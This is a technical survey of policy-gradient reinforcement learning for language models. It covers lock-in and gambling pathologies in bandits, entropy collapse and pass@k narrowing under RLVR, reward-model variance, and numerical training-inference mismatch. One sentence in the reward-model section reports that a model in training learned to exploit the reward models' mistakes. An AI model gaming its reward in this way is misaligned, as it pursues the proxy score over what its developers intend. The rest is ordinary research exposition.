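The weight can also cause lock-in where the ordinary gradient does not. Mei and Osband give an example with two equally likely states and a single parameter that sets the probability p of taking one particular action in either state. That action earns +10 in the first state and −100 in the second, and the alternative always earns 0. The ordinary gradient leads to the best policy, which never takes that action.

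The all-or-nothing weight keeps only the terms with a positive advantage. In the first state, that is the term for taking the action, and it raises p. In the second state, it is the term for avoiding the action, and it lowers p. The large negative term for taking the action in the second state disappears. The total is

5p(1 − p)(1 − 11p),

so the policy settles at p = 1/11 and loses about 4.1 per episode for good. At the normal temperature of 1 it settles at about p = 0.116. The convergence theorem therefore does not carry over to neural networks.

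Mei and Osband then tested a network with shared parameters on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The network guesses a digit and receives only a reward, which is always 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. They first trained it for 1 to 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image, then for another 10,000 steps on sampled rewards. Over 100 runs per setting, the final error rose steadily with the length of the bad training under ordinary policy gradient but stayed flat under the new rule. This is good evidence that the new rule prevents failed runs, though only on a task whose rewards have no noise.

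The rule handles noisy rewards less well. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) describes a choice between a guaranteed dollar and a slot machine that pays 50 dollars one time in a hundred, or 50 cents on average. Suppose the policy plays the machine 1 percent of the time. A jackpot has an advantage of about 49 and a weight of almost 1, while a losing play has an advantage of about −1 and a weight of 0.01. The average contribution of a play is +0.48, compared with −0.50 without the weights, so the rule makes the policy more likely to play the machine even though it is the worse choice. With a temperature of 1 and the true average reward as the baseline, the average update moves the policy to playing the machine about 69 percent of the time and keeps it there.

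Osband, who calls this the gambling pathology, reproduced it on MNIST by adding noise to the reward whenever the network guessed zero. The new rule did better than ordinary policy gradient while the noise had a standard deviation below 1. Near 1, its performance collapsed, whereas the ordinary rule got worse gradually. When every guess had equally noisy rewards, the two rules declined together. No one has yet proved convergence under random rewards.

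### Tests with sampled data

Osband's other experiments with sampled rewards mostly favour the new rule. In the original MNIST test, it closed about half the gap between ordinary policy gradient and supervised learning, which sees the correct labels. The benefit remained with 100 guesses per image, so less noise does not fully explain it. Ordinary policy gradient gives more weight to images the network already classifies well, and the new rule shifts some of that weight to harder ones.

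Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, showed how much this weighting matters in a large network. For a classifier, the exact policy gradient weights each image by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for supervised learning, uses the weight 1 − p, which omits the factor p that shrinks the update when the correct label is improbable. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, a ResNet-50 network gave the correct label an average probability of 62 percent when trained with cross-entropy and 4.2 percent when trained with the exact policy gradient, at the same learning rate. The experiment did not sample actions, so unlucky draws can't explain the failure.

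The damping is sometimes useful, however. On MNIST with at least 20 percent of the training labels wrong, training with the exact policy gradient led to fewer errors than training with cross-entropy, because it gave less weight to examples whose labels the network rightly considered improbable.

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, tested the new rule on data from out-of-date or faulty copies of the policy. When the data came from a policy 1,000 updates old, the new rule reached 2 percent error on MNIST, compared with about 8 percent for policy gradient with an exact correction for the delay. In another test, a small transformer had to output a sequence in reverse and earned a positive reward only for a perfect answer. When one episode in a thousand contained a correct answer supplied from outside, only the new rule made real progress, while PPO needed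 about one in a hundred.

That test shows that the rule learns well from a rare success. The rule can't make the policy draw the rare action in the first place. *Delightful Exploration* (Osband, 2026) proposes a separate method for choosing which actions to try.

### Slow escape, lock-in or failed runs?

The table compares how many exact-gradient updates each method takes to raise the better arm's probability to 50 percent in the two-arm example. The step size is 1 except for the escort transform, where it is ‖θ‖²/4.

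| Update | From 1 percent | From 0.1 percent | Better arm's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 540 | 5,060 | 100% |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 130 | 770 | 73% |
| Log barrier, λ = 0.01 | 210 | 420 | 95% |
| Escort transform, p = 2 | 46 | 69 | 100% |
| Alternate estimator, average update | 540 | 5,060 | 100% |
| Delightful Policy Gradient | 930 | 7,900 | 100% |

Only the log barrier and the escort transform make the time to escape grow with the logarithm of the odds against the better arm. The alternate estimator doesn't help here because its benefit comes from noise and baseline errors, which are absent from an exact average. Delightful Policy Gradient is slower than the ordinary gradient because there is no harmful arm to suppress, and its weights of around 0.6 make every step smaller. A larger step size would make up the difference.

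A fixed entropy bonus or log barrier is the safest of these remedies against lock-in, because it keeps the policy from settling on any single action, even the best one. Each of the other three can cause lock-in: the escort transform when it uses sampled rewards and no baseline, the alternate estimator when its baseline stays too low, and Delightful Policy Gradient when parameters are shared or a large reward is rare.

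Only experiments can show which remedies help failed runs, and few compare the remedies with each other. Garg and colleagues tested three on MountainCar and Acrobot, with the actions swapped halfway through. An entropy bonus did not seem to improve the ordinary estimator, which still did worse than the alternate estimator without a bonus. The escort transform did slightly better than the alternate estimator on MountainCar but worse on Acrobot, and its results depended somewhat on p. On MNIST, Osband compared entropy bonuses of many sizes with Delightful Policy Gradient. Small bonuses made almost no difference, large ones ruined accuracy by keeping the guesses too random, and none reached as low an error as Delightful Policy Gradient.

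## Language models that stop exploring during training, 2023 to 2026

A large language model is also a softmax policy, with far more actions than any bandit described so far. It writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

The model usually gets one reward, for the complete answer, so theorists can treat each prompt as a separate bandit in which every possible answer is an arm. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has 500 tokens and each has a probability of 99 percent, the whole answer has a probability of 0.7 percent. Since almost every individual answer is rare, the useful quantity is the success rate, which is the total probability of all correct answers to a prompt.

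Rewards come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, called a reward model, scores each answer after being trained on examples of which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks whether the answer is right, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or running tests on code.

### Scoring an answer against its group

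PPO normally uses another network to estimate its baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward r compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipping.

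If the model solves a problem 0.1 percent of the time and writes 16 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 percent. In the other 98.4 percent of groups, all the answers are wrong, so every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the reward provides no signal. It takes 63 groups on average, or about 1,000 answers, to get one group with a correct answer.

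When only one of 16 answers succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this update about four times as large as subtracting the average alone would. With very large groups, the division would change the factor that scales down a rare success's contribution from p to about √p, where p is the success rate. For p = 0.1 percent, the factor would rise from 0.001 to 0.032. With groups of 16, it averages only about 0.004, because nearly all groups contain no successes.

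Groups in which every answer is correct give no signal either, and they become more common as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a fix called dynamic sampling, which discards groups that are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. On Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, plain GRPO scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Five changes, added one at a time, raised the score to 50 percent. Dynamic sampling was added last and accounted for eight of the 20 points.

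Dynamic sampling does little for the problem with a 0.1 percent success rate. The model still fails to solve it in 98.4 percent of groups, and the system replaces those groups with groups from easier problems.

### When all the likely answers earn the same reward

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a prompt's exact gradient also vanishes when rewards barely vary. Its length is at most

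6·L·J·σ^(2/3),

where L is the number of tokens in the answer, J measures how strongly the logits respond to the network's parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. The bound is loose. For right-or-wrong rewards and a small success rate p, it shrinks like p^(1/3), whereas the gradient in a softmax bandit shrinks like p.

A policy at a corner is one special case of tiny σ, because it gives nearly the same answer every time and so earns nearly the same reward. But σ can also be tiny when entropy is high, as when a model spreads its probability over a million different wrong answers. Razin and colleagues thought the high-entropy case was much more relevant to language models, because their outputs are rarely close to deterministic.

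They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts whose rewards were poor and hardly varied. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering the question. PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.101 on this dataset, compared with 0.537 when it followed a short phase of supervised training on example answers.

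Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures (which flatten the token probabilities) and entropy bonuses all gave lower training rewards than the default settings. The Adam optimiser did not solve the problem either. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. A supervised phase with only 1 percent of the example answers and 40 percent of the usual steps still allowed PPO to reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after a full phase.

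Poor exploration could explain these results, since the model rarely samples a good answer. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks small enough that they could compute exact gradients. They taught a network several labels for each example, then rewarded a label that was not among them. Policy gradient failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, while supervised training succeeded quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least like 1/σ² for policy gradient but only like log(1/σ) for supervised training. With right-or-wrong rewards, σ² is roughly proportional to the success rate, so policy gradient is slow in the same way as in the two-armed bandit.

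Razin, Wang and colleagues applied the argument to reward models in a 2025 follow-up, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and give almost equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to write, which leaves the gradient close to zero.

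To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with several reward models whose scores they had put on the same scale. A large existing reward model stood in for the true human preference. One of the others ranked answers exactly as this "true" reward did but gave them closer scores, with a variance of 0.111. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models whose variances were between 0.314 and 0.630. After one epoch, or pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on Pythia's own answers.

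In the first epochs, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage disappeared with longer training because the language model learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes. The experiments used RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO's division would cancel some of the effect within a prompt because it enlarges small differences in score, along with any errors in them.

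### Entropy collapse

By 2025 some language models were becoming nearly deterministic during training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Without measures to preserve entropy, the average entropy of the models' token choices fell steeply at the start and then slowly approached zero. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The last two thirds of training contributed less than 7 percent of the improvement. *DAPO* reports the same drop in its first runs, where the answers within some groups were almost identical.

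Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b,

with a and b fitted separately for each model and type of task. When entropy reaches zero, the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. By this rule, a run whose entropy has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1 has already made 87 percent of the gain it can ever make from its starting point.

The formula's forecasts are better evidence than its close fit, which is unsurprising because entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off. From the first 36 steps of training on the Qwen2.5 models, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. These results don't show that lost entropy causes the plateau. Cui and colleagues caution that the rule may not be universal, because studies with other models or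 with data from other policies have found different patterns.

Their explanation for the fall in entropy starts from a softmax policy with a separate logit for every action. To a first approximation, one update with the ordinary gradient changes the entropy by

−η·Cov(log π(a), π(a)·A(a)),

where A(a) is the advantage and Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the better ones, and rises when a rare action turns out to be good. In runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the measured covariance closely tracked the fall in entropy and remained positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts, so much of the loss came from problems the model already handled well.

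The formula also shows why low entropy is hard to interpret. For a policy that favours the worse arm of a two-armed bandit to recover, its entropy must rise until both arms are equally likely, then fall as the policy settles on the better arm. Falling entropy is therefore a normal part of successful learning when the policy already favours the right answers, but a warning when it favours wrong ones.

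### Keeping entropy up

PPO's clip contributes to the collapse because it limits rare tokens' gains in probability much more than common tokens' gains, as it does with rare actions in a bandit. *DAPO* reports that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 20 percent. Its remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit on relative increases in probability from 20 to 28 percent and leaves the lower limit unchanged, because loosening it could push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

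Clip-Higher makes only a modest difference for any one token. Even if the token's probability rose by the maximum every round, it would still take 16 rounds to go from 1 to 50 percent, compared with 22 without it. In the *DAPO* experiments, Clip-Higher clearly raised entropy, but adding it to the earlier changes improved the AIME 2024 score by only two points, less than one problem out of 30.

Cui and colleagues target the covariance directly with two methods. A small share of tokens has very high covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the gradient from a random selection of tokens with positive covariance, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Their comparison below is from *Recipe* (2025), in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

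| Method | Average, 7B model | AIME 2024, 7B | Average, 32B model | AIME 2024, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 21.2 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 18.1 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 22.1 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 22.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it remained more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov improved accuracy slightly for the 7B model and much more for the 32B model. Changing the update rule was enough to raise the scores, so the plateau under plain GRPO was not a fixed limit of the 32B model.

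*UloRL* (2025) traces the loss of entropy to tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. When these tokens were left out of the update, entropy rose during training instead of falling. This fits the covariance account, since such tokens are very likely and rewarded.

Older remedies have done less well. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Entropy bonuses provably speed up learning in small bandits, but Cui and colleagues found them ineffective in language models. A likely reason is the size of the vocabulary, as Razin and colleagues had argued. Extra randomness in a two-armed bandit must shift probability to the other arm, but in a language model most of that probability goes to useless tokens. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds an entropy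 term to the advantage and reports better results on difficult reasoning tasks.

High entropy can also be a symptom of poor training. *DAPO* found that GRPO's way of averaging over answers penalised long, rambling ones too weakly, and entropy rose as the model produced more gibberish and repetition.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

If training makes a model repeat its most common solutions, it may lose others that it used to find occasionally. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

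Training can raise a model's average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Suppose a model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 and 0.01 percent. Pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls from 96 to 51 percent because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

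Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern for open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32B base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

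Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model, given many attempts, was guessing the right numbers by luck. They read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The result was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

Lower entropy explained only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it improved slightly but still did worse than the base model. Six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its own base model at every number of attempts.

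They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and doesn't add new ones. The evidence that it adds no new ones is weaker, because they checked whether the trained model's solutions were already plausible to the base model on only two AIME problems, with 16 answers to each. A softmax also gives every possible answer some probability, so whether a solution "exists" in the base model depends on how many attempts one allows.

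According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues answered in 2025 that training for long enough does expand what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. Studies from mid-2026 suggest that models learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

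A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time. A record of 0 out of 256 therefore doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve the problem, and part of the apparent gain could be chance. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256.

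Standard GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Chen and colleagues skipped this subtraction and gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, so each update made the wrong answers the model had just written less likely and other answers more likely. A bandit policy behaves the same way when its baseline is higher than every reward.

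Their full method, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems. The method's accuracy on single attempts was somewhat lower, with 75.6 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark compared with 77.5 for GRPO. Stopping training early was a simpler compromise. With a related method, training for 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7 to 77.4 percent but lowered pass@1 from 38.5 to 36.3.

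*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses in problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Its proposed method does better mainly by keeping the model able to solve these problems, though the tests cover only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) followed the training of a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while its pass@1 kept climbing, which the paper describes as an expansion phase followed by a sharpening phase. The early rise contradicts the claim that RLVR can only redistribute what the base model already does well, at least if success within 1,024 attempts is the test. The later pattern fits Yue and colleagues' view that most later progress is sharpening.

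*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. In this method, a teacher guides the model on problems at or beyond its limit, then reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. Part of the gain may therefore come from the teacher rather than from exploration, as in the comparison by Yue and colleagues.

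### How far the bandit theory carries over

Of the earlier results, the one about waiting time for rare successes applies best to language models. A language model doesn't start from a uniform policy, so the guarantee for uniform starts doesn't apply. Pretraining sets the initial success rate on each problem, which may be 50 percent on one problem and one in a million on another. Razin and colleagues (2025) proved that, with a separate logit for each answer and a suitable reward model, the time to reach a given improvement is at most proportional to 1/π, where π is the initial probability of a good enough answer. A short supervised phase helps because it raises that probability before reinforcement learning begins.

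A theory in which every complete answer to every prompt has its own logit doesn't explain the losses in pass@k. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so under this theory an update on freshly drawn answers would change only those answers' logits. With right-or-wrong rewards, it would raise the logits of correct answers and lower those of wrong ones. The success rate on a prompt could then never fall, whichever answers were drawn, and neither could pass@k for any k. The policy could still be slow to escape a wrong answer, but it couldn't lock in on one.

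In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one problem changes the answers to others. This is the most plausible source of the losses, and it is the only way training can affect test problems outside the training set. It also supplies a step missing from Chen and colleagues' account. They describe updates that concentrate probability on a few of a problem's correct solutions, but pass@k for that problem depends only on the total probability of its correct solutions. The concentration lowers pass@k only if it spreads to problems where the favoured approach doesn't work.

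Scores from a reward model weaken the protection further. GRPO can then favour mediocre answers over better ones it hasn't sampled, as PPO did in the bandit tests by Hsu and colleagues. Real runs can also fail for reasons that the bandit theory leaves out, such as numerical mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that computes updates.

None of these experiments demonstrates permanent lock-in. They stop after a fixed number of updates, often a few hundred or a few thousand, so they can show only that a model stopped solving a problem and did not recover before training ended. If the model's success rate on a problem is 0.01 percent, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and hardly any training run includes the same problem that often.

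In a bandit, a policy that puts all its probability on the best arm has finished learning. Similarly, a narrow model that is usually right is better for a user who wants one answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) lowered entropy on purpose in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*. After training 13,440 models, they found that ten update steps on a single unlabelled example could match or exceed the gains from reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. The method uses no correct answers, so it can help only where the model's most likely answer is already right more often than its alternatives. The same narrowing does more harm to someone who can check many answers automatically, as with code or formal proofs.

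## Small numerical errors that derail language-model training, 2025 and 2026

A language model's training run can also collapse because two programs compute its probabilities slightly differently. An inference engine, such as vLLM, generates the answers quickly, and a training engine, such as FSDP, then computes the gradients and updates the weights. Even with the same weights, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to each token. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one used to compute the gradient, which makes the training "off-policy". Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the problem in an August post and found some tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0.

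Much of the disagreement comes from rounding. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, has no values between 1 and 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice, with rounding to BF16 after each step, therefore gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. The engines add in different orders because each divides the work on a GPU differently, and the order can even depend on how many answers the engine is processing at once.

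### A push unrelated to reward

REINFORCE assumes that the draws come from the same policy whose gradient it computes. Let μ(a) be the inference engine's probability for token a, and π(a) the training engine's. If every token leads to the same reward R, there is nothing to learn and the average update should be zero. With draws from μ, the average change in the logit of token a is instead

η(μ(a) − π(a))·R.

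If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 51 percent and the training engine gives it 50 percent, the token's logit rises by 0.01ηR per draw on average, where η is the learning rate, even if every token earns the same reward R.

Subtracting the average reward removes this push for a one-token answer but not for a long one. Late in a good solution, almost any next token leads to an above-average reward, so the advantage stays positive and the push remains. The update cannot close the gap between the two engines' probabilities, because changing the weights moves both. The push keeps the same direction if the rounding errors do.

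### The importance ratio

The standard correction multiplies each answer's update by an importance ratio, which is the answer's probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. If the inference engine produces an answer twice as often as the training engine would, that answer's update is halved. This weighting makes the average gradient exactly right again.

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small errors can compound. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, the ratio over 5,000 tokens is e⁵, or about 150. If the errors have random, independent signs, they mostly cancel and the ratio is typically within about 7 percent of 1.

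Large ratios make the gradient noisy. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, measures this effect with the effective sample size, which is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 4 percent, so the batch is worth about four equally weighted answers.

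Developers therefore limit the weights. Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which corrects each token and caps its weight at a constant. Several open-source libraries adopted it within weeks. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that the cap stabilises training even when the inference engine uses much lower precision to save time. Another method, masking, discards a whole answer if its weight is too large. Both methods reduce noise but introduce some bias.

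Answers can also be out of date, because developers often make several updates from one batch, and the later updates use answers from an older policy. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) splits each token's ratio into two factors, one for the disagreement between engines and one for this staleness. PPO's usual clip limits only the staleness factor, because both probabilities it compares come from the training engine. The verl library therefore keeps the policy that wrote the answers separate from the training engine's policies.

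### Three more bits of precision

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) devised a test that any sound method should pass. They kept only the 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20 to 80 percent of the time. Correct answers were common from the start, so a long wait for the first one could not explain a failure.

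In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73 percent training accuracy in one software framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed in both. Capping the token ratios raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent, but those runs collapsed too. Masking whole answers kept training stable and reached a peak of 95 percent, but training was slow.

Qi and colleagues then switched both engines to FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 has ten bits for the digits of a number, while BF16 has seven. The next number FP16 can store after 1 is therefore 1.00098, and both orders of the earlier additions give 1.0059. FP16 has a smaller range, though, and cannot store numbers above about 65,000. With FP16, the mismatch over whole answers shrank by a factor of about 24, training accuracy reached 99 percent, and the algorithms performed almost equally well. The untrained model scored about the same on benchmarks in either format,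 so BF16 had not simply made the model's answers worse.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that the mismatch causes collapses. It introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The first comparison used REINFORCE to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, in two runs that differed only in the inference engine. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 29 to 7 percent. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the score to 53 percent.

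A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed the same contrast under GRPO with three seeds. In a test of individual tokens during the first ten training steps, 17.3 percent of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update with vLLM, and none did with VeXact. Capping token ratios and also rejecting badly mismatched answers came close to VeXact's results. However, all these experiments used mathematics problems.

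### Why the gap grows during training

Rounding errors are present from the first step, yet many runs improve for hundreds of steps before they collapse. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *Beyond Precision* (2026) that training itself enlarges the mismatch. Their Qwen3-4B run collapsed around step 300, as the mismatch rose. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low with the same number formats and engines. They suspect that large updates move the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects, but they did not test this directly.

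Longer answers add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They therefore wait until about 1.8 times the step at which this surge occurs, then halve the learning rate repeatedly until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

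This account fits the VeXact experiment if collapse requires both a mismatch and large enough updates, because removing either would then prevent it. The evidence on other remedies conflicts. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, capping token ratios was the only ratio correction that prevented collapse, but Qi and colleagues found that capping them failed and masking whole answers worked. Zhang and colleagues report that FP16 did not prevent collapse in their test.

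### Models that switch between experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, which may change the output a lot.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same text through the training and inference engines. About 10 percent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 percent of tokens had a different choice in at least one layer. Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records the inference engine's choices and makes the training engine use the same experts. This halved the divergence between the engines and slowed training by about 3 percent. The table shows the results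 of runs of up to 180 steps with one update per batch. The scores are each run's best average over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with capped ratios | GRPO with routing replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 62.2%, collapsed at step 60 | 66.2%, collapsed at step 105 | 71.8%, no collapse |
| Base | 61.7%, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2%, no collapse | 70.7%, no collapse |

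Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team found less benefit from routing replay. They used a harsher setting, with 8-bit numbers for inference and BF16 for training. With one update per batch, routing replay did not improve the scores, and runs without the ratio correction collapsed rapidly even with routing replay. With two or more updates per batch, however, training needed both clipping and routing replay to remain stable.

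They point out that replay has its own drawback, because it trains the model with experts that its current router might not choose. *PR2* (2026) is designed to keep the replayed choices closer to the router's own choices as it changes.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues on the Qwen team had earlier changed the ratio itself in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025). They observed that a single update changed about 10 percent of the experts a model used for the same answer, which made token ratios between the old and new policies erratic. Their method, GSPO, instead uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. A constant log-probability difference of 0.001 per token gives a GSPO ratio of 1.001 at any length. The clipping limits are therefore tight, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. GSPO trained stably without routing replay, and Alibaba used it for its Qwen3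 models.

A fixed cap on token ratios has a further drawback, which Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive from the softmax. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and the engines' odds for it differ by a factor of e^ε, the ratio is

p + (1 − p)·e^ε.

When the training engine's odds for a token are twice the inference engine's, the ratio of their probabilities is 1.9 if the training engine gives the token 10 percent, but 1.01 if it gives it 99 percent. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore limits mainly rare tokens, as PPO's clip does. Yu and colleagues instead use the cap 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability and λ is a constant, so the same disagreement about the odds triggers it at every probability. On three mixture-of-experts models, their method had the highest average score over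 five mathematics benchmarks among the corrections they compared.

Score centering calculates the push that the mismatch would cause and subtracts it from the update, without using ratios. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Marek and Ryabinin report that they struggled to find natural settings where the strongest corrections performed differently within a few GPU-hours, so they had to deliberately use very coarse rounding and very old answers. This suggests that a good correction can often handle ordinary mismatch, at least in short runs. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) found that score centering can deteriorate as the answers get older.

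### Large runs that went as predicted

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the main evidence that such training can be predictable. In experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the success rate after C GPU-hours with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their recipe, ScaleRL, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the fit gives A = 0.61, C_mid of about 2,500 GPU-hours and B = 1.92. With these values, a run makes 97 percent of its total gain within 16,000 GPU-hours. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

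They also trained ScaleRL three times independently. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. This spread is far smaller than the one researchers had found between seeds on simulated robots, but three runs are too few to reveal rare failures.

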